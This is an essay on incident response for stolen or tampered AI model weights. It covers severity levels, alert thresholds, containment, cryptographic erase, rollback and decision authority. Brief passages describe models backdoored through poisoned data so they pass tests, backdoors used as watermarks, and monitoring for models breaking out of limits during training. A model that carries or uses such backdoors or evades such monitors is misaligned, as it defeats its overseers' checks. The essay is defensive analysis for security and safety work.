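A low-tier model is no more capable than one anyone can download. A middle-tier model is more capable, but tests have found no serious danger. A high-tier model could substantially help with something like a major cyberattack, or is a checkpoint the developer expects to become such a model.

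| Evidence | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access possible | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Access confirmed | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Transfer likely | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Copy confirmed outside | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At level 1, someone reviews the case the same day. At level 2, the on-call responder starts work immediately. Level 3 brings in the whole response team at any hour, and level 4 adds the company's leaders. Nelson and colleagues call adding resources "escalation" and involving more senior managers "elevation", so level 3 escalates the response and level 4 also elevates it.

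For a high-tier model, a confirmed read is enough for level 4, because stronger evidence may arrive only minutes later, when the model may already have been stolen. For a low-tier model, even a confirmed copy stays at level 2, because the thief has gained little that wasn't already public. But an intruder who took an old model may be able to reach a new one, so the team should use the tier of the best model that the compromised account could open, even if the intruder read a different one.

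Missing logs should move a case down a row in the table, to stronger evidence, because an intruder may have deleted them. Gomez and colleagues point out that a threshold can't work if nobody has the data needed to apply it. A developer that keeps no record of outbound traffic can't reach "transfer likely", and its worst thefts might stay at "access confirmed" until the stolen model turned up somewhere.

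Responders should rate urgency separately from severity. If the developer finds its model on a foreign server a month after the theft, the incident is as severe as it can be, but another ten minutes will make little difference. An unexplained read of a middle-tier model is only level 3, yet the transfer may still be running. Responders should first handle any case in which weights may still be leaving, whatever its level.

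The scale does not include the thief's identity, which is defensible at the start, when nobody knows it. It also covers only theft. A scale for altered weights would need levels of evidence ranging from a changed hash to an altered model in use.

### How likely does a theft have to be?

A severity level determines how fast people respond, but not whether they should take an expensive step such as pausing a training run. To decide that, a developer can compare the chance of a theft with the cost of acting. All the numbers that follow are invented.

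Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unusual reads of a checkpoint is part of a theft. An alert goes off for half of the thefts and for 1% of the innocent reads, so it is 50 times likelier under theft. Out of 100,000 unusual reads, 100 are thefts, and they set off 50 alerts. The other 99,900 are innocent, and they set off 999. Of the 1,049 alerts, 50 are real, or about 4.8%. The same calculation in odds is:

odds after the alert = odds before × 50 = (1 ÷ 999) × 50 ≈ 0.05

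probability = 0.05 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 4.8%

So even a fairly good alert is wrong about 95% of the time, because thefts are so rare to begin with. It can still justify acting. An action is worth taking when:

probability of theft × loss that the action avoids > cost of the action

Pausing 100,000 accelerators for 12 hours, at $3 an hour each, costs $3.6 million. If the pause would avoid a loss of $120 million, the threshold for pausing is a 3% probability of theft (3.6 ÷ 120). At 4.8%, the expected saving is about $5.7 million, so the developer should pause the run even though theft is unlikely.

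That assumes the pause is the only thing the developer can do. Cheaper actions have much lower thresholds:

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided if there is a theft | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | $2,000 | $12 million | about 0.02% |
| Block outbound connections | $50,000 | $96 million | about 0.05% |
| Pause the run, with nothing else done | $3.6 million | $120 million | 3% |
| Pause the run after blocking connections | $3.6 million | $24 million | 15% |

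The figure for suspending an account assumes that this stops only one theft in ten, since the thief may hold other accounts, but suspension is still worth doing on very weak evidence. If blocking connections removes 80% of the expected loss, as assumed, the pause can save only $24 million. The threshold for the pause then rises to 15%, so an alert at 4.8% no longer justifies it. Each action therefore needs its own trigger, and the trigger for an expensive action should depend on which cheaper ones have already worked.

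More evidence can change the answer quickly. If investigators find outbound traffic that is 20 times more likely if there was a theft, the probability of theft rises from 4.8% to about 50%, and the pause is worthwhile even with the connections blocked. Weak signals can also add up. One alert that is only 5 times more likely if there was a theft gives a probability of 0.5%, but three together give about 11%. Gomez and colleagues recommend assessing incidents with a shared cause as a group, and a developer could group small reads by several accounts in the same week. Combining signals this way is valid only if they are independent. One misconfigured backup job could produce both a strange read and strange traffic, and then the second signal would add almost no evidence of theft.

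The calculation starts from the share of unusual reads that are thefts, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same alert implies only a 0.5% chance of theft. The pause would then be a mistake, but suspending the account and blocking connections would still be justified. Actions that cause little disruption make sense across a wide range of guesses about this share, but the case for a more disruptive one can depend on a guess that nobody can check.

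The loss is also hard to estimate, and the model's capability tier is probably the best guide to it. A developer that counts only its own lost revenue will set its thresholds too high, since much of the harm from a stolen high-tier model would fall on other people.

### False alarms

One objection to thresholds this low is that they will exhaust the staff. In the example, there are about 20 false alarms for every real one. An actual developer might go years without a theft, and its responders would see only false alarms in that time. Someone who has got up at 3 a.m. for twenty broken evaluation jobs will be slower to get up for the next alert, so each false alarm both interrupts work and makes people less likely to respond to a real theft. The formula includes this second harm only if the developer adds it to the cost of acting. Otherwise, the formula would justify suspending an account after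 every unusual read, since even the 1 in 1,000 chance before any alert is above the threshold.

Nelson and colleagues recommend tuning monitoring tools until false alarms and missed attacks fall to "acceptable levels", but leave each organisation to decide what is acceptable. CoSAI similarly advises clear alert thresholds and a well-calibrated baseline. Tuning helps, but a less sensitive monitor will also miss more slow thefts.

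When an account reads the weights unexpectedly, software can take simple, reversible steps before alerting anyone. It can suspend the account, block its connections, save the logs and look for a job that explains the read. If it finds one, it restores access within minutes. It calls a person only if the read remains unexplained or a second record also points to theft. People then see fewer alerts, and the ones they see are more likely to be real.

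This doesn't remove the problem entirely. If software suspends the account that runs the training job, the whole cluster stops, which costs $300,000 an hour in the example. For that account, it would be better to block unapproved connections and leave the job running. Engineers who keep losing access may also start making private copies of the weights to avoid the delays, which would make theft easier. And if a single alert is enough to pause a run, a saboteur can cost the developer $3.6 million by triggering one, so a pause should require evidence from at least two separate systems.

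The developer can also check its guesses against its own record. Suppose it has investigated 100 of these alerts in two years and found no theft. If each alert really had a 4.8% chance of being a theft, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be less than 1%. Either thefts are rarer than the developer assumed, in which case it should raise the threshold for waking people, or its investigators have dismissed a real one. Somebody who didn't work on the original cases should re-examine a sample of them before anyone changes the thresholds.

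## What do containment, eradication and recovery mean when a copy cannot be recalled?

Under the general standards, a developer that has declared an incident contains the damage, eradicates the cause and recovers. These stages make sense for systems the developer controls, but none of them reaches a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. A team could complete all three and still leave a thief with a working model.

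Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and eradication as mitigating its effects, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws the intruder exploited. During recovery, staff return systems to normal operation and confirm that they work. In its draft AI profile, NIST leaves containment and eradication to standard practice when the target is an AI system. It considers containment more urgent because AI-initiated incidents can outpace people, but says the methods "remain the same". The methods for dealing with an intruder do remain the same, but there is no standard method for dealing with the stolen copy.

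### Containment splits into three jobs

For weights, preventing an incident from expanding involves three jobs:

| Job | Typical steps | Finished when | Do the standard steps cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the intruder's access | Suspend accounts, end sessions, cancel jobs | None of the intruder's logins, jobs or links works | Yes |
| Stop further copies | Block outbound connections and portable drives, search for copies inside the network | No weights are leaving, and every copy inside matches the register | Mostly |
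| Limit what an outside copy can do | Warn likely victims, ask hosts to remove the copy, strengthen defences against it | Perhaps never | No |

Suspending an account may not stop a transfer already under way. A login session can stay active after the password is changed, and a job already on the cluster may keep running after its owner loses access. Many storage systems also issue download links that work for anyone who has them until the links expire. The playbook should list the command for ending each of these, since a responder who only disables the account could wrongly believe the transfer had stopped.

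Thieves often gather data on one machine inside a network before sending it out. If responders find the weights there, they may still be able to prevent the theft, so it is worth searching for new, very large files as soon as they have blocked outbound connections. A training run still in progress keeps producing better checkpoints that thieves could steal. The developer can redirect those checkpoints to fresh storage with new accounts and keys, or halt the run if whoever has that authority agrees.

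Suppose a thief has copied 60% of one checkpoint when responders cut the connection. Checkpoints saved a few hours apart late in a training run differ only slightly, so the thief could probably fill the gap with parts of the next one. Responders should protect the neighbouring checkpoints as closely as the one the thief was copying.

Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure will last, from an emergency workaround of a few hours to a permanent change. A block on all outbound traffic should last only a few hours, because customers and partners need some of those connections. The fresh storage might be used for two weeks while investigators examine the old system. A cut in the number of people who can read the weights should be permanent.

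Revision 3 describes nothing equivalent to limiting an outside copy. Its examples of containment, which include quarantining malware and moving an infected computer to an isolated network, all act on systems that the organisation or its suppliers run. If traffic records show that the weights went to an account at a commercial cloud company, the developer may briefly be able to go further by telephoning that company and asking it to freeze the account. This is as close as anyone can get to recalling a copy, but it works only if the thief hasn't already moved the file elsewhere, and the developer may never find out whether that happened.

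### Why corrections to a deployed model don't reach the thief

AI developers already have ways to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the idea, drawing on incident response in cybersecurity. They describe five kinds of correction:

- **User restrictions**, such as blocking particular people or serving only an approved list.
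- **Frequency limits**, such as a cap on the number of prompts in an hour.
- **Capability restrictions**, such as filtering the model's answers, shortening the text it can handle at once or trying to train a dangerous ability out of it.
- **Use restrictions**, such as banning high-stakes applications or disconnecting the model from outside tools.
- **Shutdown**, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power or destroying the model.

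All of these act on the developer's own servers, files or customers, and a thief who runs the model elsewhere depends on none of them. Training a dangerous ability out of the model changes only the developer's copy. If the developer destroyed the model, the thief would have the last copy. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and they list exfiltration among the ways to lose that control.

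Corrections may still be useful in the response, because the thief can use the stolen copy to attack the original. Someone with the weights can search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, without risking a ban, and then try them on the version that customers use. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which one company's model leaks and people use it to devise attacks on a second company's more capable model. The second company withdraws its model, then uses a copy of the leaked one to train its detection systems. A developer whose own model has been stolen could likewise train its detection systems with the copy it still has, and tighten the filters on its public service in the meantime.

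Other measures can reduce the harm the stolen copy does. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could give the makers of widely used programs early access to it, so that they can find and fix the flaws first. It could also tell governments what the model can do. These measures need preparation, but the existing literature offers little guidance. O'Brien and colleagues leave exfiltration to security experts. RAND interviewed such experts for its study of how to protect weights, but calls planning for harm after a theft important but outside its scope. The developer therefore has to write most of this part of the playbook itself, based on what its own model could do in the wrong hands.

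### Watching an intruder costs more than usual

Responders sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn more. An intruder who has been inside for weeks may have several ways back in, and blocking the one that responders know about alerts the intruder to the investigation. Nelson and colleagues recommend balancing the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly (RS.MA-03).

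If a team applied that balance literally to a weight theft, it would probably make the wrong choice, because the service hasn't stopped, there is no pressure to restore it, and watching appears harmless. Nelson and colleagues give more relevant advice under RS.MI, where they discuss redirecting an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where responders can monitor the attacker. They warn that deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or reach other systems, and they want the team to consult the legal department first.

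Watching an intruder before containing the intrusion is more dangerous when the target is model weights, and the danger comes sooner. In many intrusions, another hour of watching adds some damage to what the intruder has already done. At 10 Gbit/s, an hour is long enough to copy a 2 TB model twice, and the developer can't recall either copy.

The developer can often avoid the choice by restricting the data rather than the intruder's account. If responders slow the outbound connection to 10 megabits per second, the intruder can copy at most 4.5 GB, or about 0.2% of the model, while they watch for an hour. They could also replace the checkpoint with a decoy, such as a file of the same size containing random numbers or an old, weak model. The developer has to prepare the decoy in advance, since nobody will have time to make a convincing one during a transfer, and the thief will discover the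 swap when they try to run it.

Watching the intruder is easier to justify when they have no route to the weights, or when responders have closed every known route out. Even after taking a complete copy, the intruder could return for a later checkpoint, so the developer should protect later checkpoints before it lets anyone watch. The playbook can require responders to restrict the data first and consider observation afterwards. Lawyers can approve that rule in advance, which avoids a legal discussion during a transfer.

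### Eradication removes the intruder but not the copy

Eradication in a training environment involves the usual work, but more of it. Nelson and colleagues recommend identifying every affected machine and service and checking other likely targets for signs of the intruder. If a team skips this or does it superficially, the incident could continue indefinitely elsewhere.

A training cluster has places to hide malicious code that an office network lacks. An intruder could add a command to the template for training jobs, or to the packaged software that each job loads, so that the scheduler runs it on thousands of machines every time a job starts. A checkpoint can also be a foothold, because some common file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. Responders who rebuild every machine and then load such a checkpoint would let the intruder back in. They should also remove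 all known footholds at roughly the same time, or the intruder can use one that remains to restore the others.

After eradication, the intruder has no access and the flaws are closed, but the stolen weights still run exactly as before. NIST's definition of eradication includes mitigating an incident's effects, and the main effect of a theft is a copy that the developer cannot delete or disable.

CoSAI advises reverting to a secure version of a model or retraining it from a trusted baseline. This repairs altered weights but does not stop a thief from using a stolen copy. A developer might still want to replace the stolen model on its public service, since attacks that a thief perfects on the old weights may work less well on new ones. That benefit is a reason to bring forward a planned release, but it hardly justifies spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the same model again.

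### Evidence that contains the model

CoSAI's advice to preserve copies of the weights as evidence is suitable only when the weights have been altered. Even then, one copy is enough, and it should have its own encryption key, an entry in the register and a deletion date. An outside forensic firm can examine it on the developer's premises. If the weights were stolen, the developer can instead use the checkpoint's hash and the records of who read the checkpoint as evidence, neither of which would help a thief.

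Forensic evidence can itself contain the model. Responders who follow the SANS checklist copy the memory and disks of affected machines. This is normally good practice, but the memory of an inference server may contain part or all of the model in readable form, so an investigator who saves a memory image to a laptop may be making an unregistered copy of the weights. These images need the same protection as checkpoints, and the people who take them need to know that the images may contain weights.

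### When destroying a key can disable a stolen copy

The developer can disable a stolen copy only if the copy is encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key. The developer can then destroy the key, so that nobody can ever open the file.

Organisations already use this method, called cryptographic erase, on storage they are about to discard or reuse. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describes sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Cryptographic erase does this by destroying the key and leaving the encrypted data in place. It can therefore work on a stolen disk, but the "level of effort" should then be that of a foreign intelligence service rather than someone who buys a used drive.

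Four conditions have to hold:

- **Everything the thief took was encrypted.** A single readable copy of the weights defeats the purpose. Storage systems usually decrypt files automatically for any authorised account, so a thief who used a stolen login probably got readable weights. The exception mostly applies to stolen disks, backups and raw copies of a storage volume.
- **The encryption is strong.** BitRaser, a company that sells data-erasing software, summarises NIST's guidance as requiring at least 128-bit strength.
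- **The developer can destroy every copy of the key.** BitRaser's summary warns that the method may not suit keys that somebody has backed up, deposited with a third party or stored externally. NIST expanded the types of key that organisations may use for cryptographic erase in the final version of the guidelines, so a developer whose cloud provider manages its keys should check whether its arrangement qualifies.
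- **The developer has saved its own model.** It must re-encrypt its copies under a new key and confirm that they open before destroying the old key, or it will lose the model too.

After replacing the key, the developer also has to delete the old one, because many key management systems keep old keys so that old files stay readable.

If a thief has stolen the encrypted weights but not the key, destroying the key permanently removes the risk that the thief will come back for it or bribe an employee who can reach it. This doesn't help if somebody has already copied the key, so the developer should treat the weights as exposed unless the key records are complete and show no unexplained use.

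### Recovery is mostly about trust

To recover from a weight theft, the developer has to establish whether it can trust the weights it still has and the systems that hold them. The theft itself does not interrupt service, so there is no service to restore.

NIST's draft profile describes a range of recoveries for AI systems. The simplest involve restoring data from a backup or changing credentials. Harder ones may require going back to an older version, and the hardest may require complete retraining. The right choice depends on what the intruder could change. If the records show that the intruder could only read files, the theft is no reason to discard any training. If the intruder could also write to checkpoint storage, or edit the training code or data, the developer has to find the last checkpoint it can trust.

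Suppose an intruder first logs in on 4 November, gains permission to change files on 9 November, and is discovered on 19 November. Responders compute the hash of every stored checkpoint, compare it with the signed list that the training software made, and rule out any checkpoint that doesn't match. A checkpoint that matches could still be sabotaged. If the intruder changed the training data on 10 November, a checkpoint saved on 12 November would contain a sabotaged model and still match its hash. The last trusted checkpoint is therefore the latest one that matches its hash and was saved before the intruder gained permission to change files on 9 November.

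Going back to it discards ten days of training. On 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, the cost is:

100,000 × 24 hours × 10 days × $3 = $72 million

If the developer can't tell from the logs when the intruder gained permission to change files, it has to assume this happened at the first login. It then loses 15 days, or $108 million. In this example, a reliable record of permissions is worth $36 million.

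The developer can reduce the loss in two ways. It can restart from the trusted checkpoint and seal the later ones without deleting them. If investigators clear the later checkpoints within three days, the developer can resume from the latest one and will have lost about three days instead of ten. It can also repeat parts of the suspect training and compare the results. Repeating one hour from each of the ten days costs $3 million. A large difference would suggest tampering, but training on many machines rarely gives exactly the same numbers twice, so investigators would have to decide how much difference is normal. The check would also miss brief tampering in an hour that nobody repeated.

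Testing a model is useful but can't show by itself that the model is trustworthy. NIST's draft suggests testing backups of models for poisoning, and CoSAI recommends checking a restored model's robustness, bias and performance before it returns to full service. But a model that misbehaves only when its input contains one particular phrase will pass any test that leaves the phrase out, and nobody can test every phrase. A record showing that nobody had the chance to alter the file is therefore stronger evidence than a good test score.

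All of this assumes that an old checkpoint still exists. A developer that keeps only the last week's checkpoints could not go back ten days. Keeping one a week throughout a 90-day run means storing about 13 checkpoints, which take up about 130 TB if each holds 2 TB of weights and 8 TB of other training state. The storage costs little compared with $72 million, but each checkpoint is another complete model that could be stolen, so they should be offline and encrypted. NIST's draft recommends backing up clean training data and configuration files as well as validated models. A rollback needs all of them, because any data the intruder had changed would corrupt the restored run too.

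Nelson and colleagues recommend restoring services in the right order and fixing the causes of an incident before restored systems go back into use. For a training environment, a sensible order is logs first, then accounts and keys, then checkpoint storage, then the training run. Outbound connections should come back last, one approved destination at a time.

### Replacing hardware

Some intruders hide in the firmware that starts a machine or controls its parts, where reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove them. Nelson and colleagues warn that the hardware of every compromised system may need to be replaced when the attacker is highly sophisticated and investigators haven't uncovered all of its methods. Both conditions could easily hold if an intelligence service had stolen the weights.

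Following this advice literally could be impossible for a large cluster. If an accelerator costs $30,000, replacing 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion, and getting new ones might take months. But the advice covers only compromised systems, and an investigation may be able to narrow these down. The most likely candidates are the machines that give control over others, such as login servers, storage controllers and the small management computers that let administrators operate a server remotely. Replacing 200 servers at $20,000 each would cost $4 million, less than a day of training costs in the example above.

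The developer could reinstall the accelerators' firmware and check that it matches the manufacturer's version. This is weaker than replacing the accelerators, since malicious firmware may be able to misreport what is installed. Confidential computing hardware, which RAND recommends for protecting weights in use, can usually produce a signed statement of the software it has loaded, which would make the check more trustworthy. This helps recovery only if the developer installed the hardware before the incident.

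Old disks being retired may still contain checkpoints, which could cause another leak. Before any disk leaves the building, the developer should destroy it, or erase it and verify the erasure.

### Closing the intrusion while the exposure stays open

Nelson and colleagues say organisations should declare the end of recovery when they meet set criteria (RC.RP-06), and then complete an after-action report. A single closing date is hard to set for a weight theft. The incident could stay open for years if the team waits until the stolen copy stops mattering, but if the team closes it once the intruder is gone, people may forget that somebody else has the model.

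It is better to keep two records. The developer can close the record of the intrusion when all of these are true:

- The team has disabled, replaced or rebuilt every account, key and machine that the intruder used.
- The team knows how the intruder got in, and somebody outside the team has tried the same attack on the repaired systems and failed.
- Every model in training or in use descends from a trusted checkpoint.
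- The logs are complete, and for at least 30 days they have shown no unexplained reads or transfers of weights.
- The incident commander has recorded in writing what left: nothing, encrypted weights, part of a model, a whole model or "unknown".

The 30-day period is an example, chosen because a patient thief could spread a transfer over about a month. The team may never find out how the intruder got in. In that case, it should record that the route is unknown, replace anything that could have let the intruder in, and have a named senior manager accept the remaining risk.

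Unless the answer to the last item is "nothing", the developer opens an exposure record for the model. It lists which checkpoint was taken, what the model can do, whether the thief could have the key, and whom the developer has warned. The record needs an owner and a regular review, perhaps every three months. Other teams should consult it too because, for example, a safety assessment that relies on the developer's filters to prevent misuse no longer holds for an exposed model.

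The owner should also watch for signs that the stolen copy is in use. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee argues that if a state stole a model and then published it or offered it as a service, the original developer could easily recognise it. He suggests, among other methods, training in a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret prompt that only the developer knows. "Easily" is probably too strong, since a thief could weaken the response by training the model further. An attacker might also find and exploit the backdoor. The method also depends on the thief letting outsiders use the model. If an intelligence service ran it privately, the developer would have nothing to test, so the owner should not close the record just because no one has seen the copy in use.

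The developer has better reasons to close the incident if it has destroyed the key to an encrypted copy and all four conditions hold, or if anyone can download an equally capable model, so the thief no longer has an advantage. RAND observes that once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies of it. If the thief publishes a dangerous model, the developer can therefore stop guarding its own copies so closely, but far more people can now misuse the model, so the work of warning and helping those it could hurt has to continue.

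## Who should have the authority to decide what?

A playbook has to name who may order each step, because a responder who must first find out who decides will probably act too late. The general standards define the roles and give a sensible rule about authority, but they leave the hardest decisions about model weights to each developer.

### NIST's roles and its rule on authority

Nelson and colleagues describe who usually takes part in a response. Leaders oversee and fund it. Incident handlers confirm that an incident has happened, gather evidence and limit the damage. Lawyers review plans and contracts, and give advice when a case could lead to a prosecution or a lawsuit. Human resources may join if an employee is a suspect. Asset owners, the people in charge of the affected systems or data, advise on what to restore first. Third parties such as cloud providers act within the limits of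 their contracts.

Two of these roles, the asset's owner and leadership, are awkward when the asset is a model in training. The owner is usually the head of training, who knows best how a pause would affect the run but is also under pressure to finish it on time. The owner's advice is valuable, but somebody else should decide whether to stop. Leaders can be hard to reach. Nelson and colleagues write that leadership "may have" the authority over high-impact actions, such as shutting down critical services. If an incident happens at night, a developer that adopts this arrangement without adding to it will need to wake an executive before anyone can take those actions.

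Everyone with duties in a response should have the authority those duties require (GV.RR-02.R2). A developer can test each role against this rule. An on-call responder who has to limit damage at night needs the power to cut outbound connections then. An incident commander, who directs the response, needs some power over the training run if they have to keep an intruder away from the new checkpoints it produces. The test can also show when a role has too much power. For example, someone who only has to stop a file transfer doesn't need to be able to wipe a cluster.

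### CoSAI's responsibility matrix

CoSAI goes further than NIST by giving an example matrix of who does what, which it tells companies to adapt. The responsible person does the work, the accountable person has the final say, and others are consulted or kept informed.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
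| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The matrix gives each activity exactly one accountable role, which prevents many arguments. It also lets the incident commander take a model offline without an executive's approval, although NIST suggests leaders may want to control high-impact actions like this.

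Some of the entries need changing for weight theft. The AI engineer both carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it, so an engineer who can read the weights could end up investigating themselves. Consulting a lawyer before taking a model offline is reasonable on a weekday, but at night the delay could make the action too late to help. Taking a model offline also doesn't stop a thief from copying a checkpoint from storage.

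The matrix also omits four decisions that matter more in a theft:

- **Halting training.** A run that continues may keep writing better checkpoints to storage that the intruder can read.
- **Cutting the cluster's outbound network.** This is the action most likely to save the model, and it may interrupt other people's work.
- **Suspending a senior researcher's access.** A junior responder will hesitate to do this without written permission.
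- **Calling in government.** Police and security agencies may be able to trace a copy abroad, but the company can't undo the call.

The table has no columns for company leaders, human resources or the cloud provider, each of whom has a part in at least one of these decisions. CoSAI wrote its framework for AI systems that already serve users, which probably explains the gaps.

CoSAI's second matrix, which covers playbook maintenance, makes product managers accountable for setting a playbook's severity, impact and priority. A product manager can judge how an outage would affect customers, but is badly placed to judge what an intelligence service could do with a stolen model. The head of security should therefore set these ratings for a weight theft playbook.

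### A decision table for weights

The table below is a proposal built from the standards, and no standard or company has adopted it. The time limits are judgements that a developer should adjust to its own systems.

| Action | Who may order it | Pre-authorised? | How long it lasts without renewal | Who can reverse it | Who acts if that person is absent or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | On-call responder | Yes, on written criteria | Until the incident closes | Incident commander, with written reasons | Second on-call responder |
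| Suspend an account that is reading weights without explanation | On-call responder, or software | Yes, whoever owns the account | 4 hours | Incident commander | Second on-call responder |
| Cut the cluster's outbound connections | On-call responder | Yes | 4 hours, then only approved destinations reopen | Incident commander | Second on-call responder, with the cloud provider as backup |
| Suspend all of a senior person's access | Incident commander | Yes, if that person could reach the weights or control the account involved | 24 hours | Head of security, advised by human resources and a lawyer | Deputy commander who reports to a different manager |
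| Pause the training run | Incident commander | Yes, if two separate systems point to theft or tampering | 6 hours | Chief executive, in writing | Deputy commander |
| Take a public model offline | Incident commander | Only if someone may be copying weights from its servers | 2 hours | Chief executive, in writing | Deputy commander |
| Wipe or rebuild a machine | Head of security | No, because investigators must save the evidence first | Permanent | Nobody | Incident commander, with an outside response firm |
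| Call in police or a security agency | Head of legal | Yes, if weights of a high-tier model have probably left | Permanent | Nobody | Deputy head of legal, or the chief executive |

The on-call responder can order steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. More disruptive or less reversible steps require a more senior person or more evidence. Calling in government is an exception because it is irreversible but authorised in advance. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations notify law enforcement based on criteria in the response plan and management approval, and that designated people make the contact. Management can approve a defined set of cases months before an incident, so that the head of legal only has to confirm that the incident fits one of them.

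In the table, different people decide whether to suspend an account and whether to remove all of its owner's access. If the chief scientist's account is copying a checkpoint at 3 a.m., the on-call responder should suspend it at once, as they would any other. The incident commander decides whether to remove all of the chief scientist's access, including email and entry to the building, because that is a serious step against someone whose password may have been stolen.

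The people who can reverse a decision may also come under suspicion. If the chief executive is a suspect, the power to end a pause should pass to a named board member. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a similar arrangement for complaints. Staff can report a breach of the policy to more than one person, and if the complaint concerns the officer who runs the policy, at least one of those people must be a board member.

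Responders also need protection when they use their written authority. A responder who cuts off a senior colleague's access because of suspicious activity that turns out to be a broken script will be criticized for it. The response policy should state that nobody will be disciplined for using a power in the table in good faith, and the chief executive should repeat this publicly the first time someone uses one mistakenly.

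### Should responders be able to stop a training run?

The most contentious row lets an incident commander pause training. One argument for this is speed. If the responder has to call the commander, who calls the head of training, who calls the chief executive, and each call takes five minutes, 15 minutes pass before anyone gives an order. A thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection can copy about 1.1 TB in that time.

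But this supports letting responders cut the network more than it supports letting them stop the run, because pausing the run doesn't interrupt the copying of an existing checkpoint. A pause prevents new checkpoints and stops any malicious code inside the training job. Those benefits build up over hours, so the decision can usually wait for the incident commander and a second piece of evidence.

Suspected tampering strengthens the case for a pause, because pausing loses useful computing time only if the suspicion is wrong. If an intruder has altered the training data, the developer will have to discard whatever the run learns from then on. Continuing for another six hours would then waste as much computing time as pausing, and would leave a damaged model that somebody has to investigate.

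The other argument in favour is that an incident commander from the security team is under less commercial pressure. The head of training may have a launch date to meet, and the chief executive may be watching a competitor. A pause would set both of them back, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company. The incident commander has less reason to hope that an alert is false, but still works for the company and may own its shares, so is not fully independent.

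But a mistaken pause is expensive. On the 100,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier examples, every idle hour costs $300,000, and a large run doesn't always restart cleanly. A commander whose career would suffer from a missed theft, but not from a late model, will pause too readily. One who has been reprimanded for a false alarm may not pause at all. Giving the decision to the head of training would create the opposite bias, toward keeping the run going.

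A saboteur could also provoke a shutdown. Requiring evidence of theft from two separate systems makes this only slightly harder, since an intruder who can read from storage may also be able to send a few hundred gigabytes of junk to an unfamiliar address. Doing so would reveal the account and route the saboteur used. An intruder who wants the weights would rather stay hidden, so provoked shutdowns are mainly a risk from people who want to delay the developer.

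OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring for models breaking out of their limits during training and testing. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

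The best feature of this rule is that nobody has to prove something is wrong in order to stop, so a team that can't agree on what it is seeing should end up pausing. A developer could apply the same default to weights, but it would have to change the rest of the rule. The rule covers the behaviour of models, so a person who uses a stolen storage account to copy a checkpoint might never trigger it. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing a concern. Adding the 30 minutes for checking makes an hour, which is too slow for a fast transfer. OpenAI's description lists three teams but no single person, so it isn't clear who would decide if the research team wanted to continue and the security team didn't.

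### Time limits

A time limit on the commander's decisions makes mistakes less expensive and still lets the commander act. If a commander pauses the example run at 03:00 on a Saturday and nobody reviews the decision until 09:00 on Monday, the company loses 54 hours, or $16.2 million. With a six-hour limit, it loses at most $1.8 million before someone else must review the evidence. Six hours should be enough to match the reads against scheduled jobs, obtain the provider's traffic records and move new checkpoints to separate storage.

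The time limit on a pause means little if the incident commander can also renew it. In the proposed table, the commander can order a pause, but only the chief executive can extend it past six hours. This exposes the decision to commercial pressure again, but only after the developer has several hours of evidence and has taken the urgent steps.

If the network reopened automatically after four hours, an intruder who knew about the time limit could wait and try again. The full block in the table is therefore followed by a narrower one that leaves only approved destinations open. Similarly, a paused training run should resume only when new checkpoints are going to fresh storage that the intruder has never been able to reach. If the chief executive doesn't answer and this condition isn't met, the decision should pass to the next person on the list while the run stays paused.

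A saboteur who provoked one six-hour pause a month would cost the developer $21.6 million a year. To reduce this risk, it would be better to require stronger evidence after repeated false alarms of the same kind, and to find out who is causing them, than to set a fixed limit on how often commanders can pause a run. An attacker could use up a fixed allowance with two false alarms and then steal the weights while the commander had no power to respond.

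The company's leaders should decide on longer pauses. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said it was slowing down because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. On the example cluster, a complete stop of that length would cost about $101 million. An incident commander should not make that decision alone, and has plenty of time to ask the leaders before a pause gets that long.

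### What developers have published about who decides

Most published policies specify who may approve a model's release, a slower decision than how to respond to a theft. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This process is reasonable for a launch, but nobody could convene the group during a 27-minute transfer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the arrangement may change.

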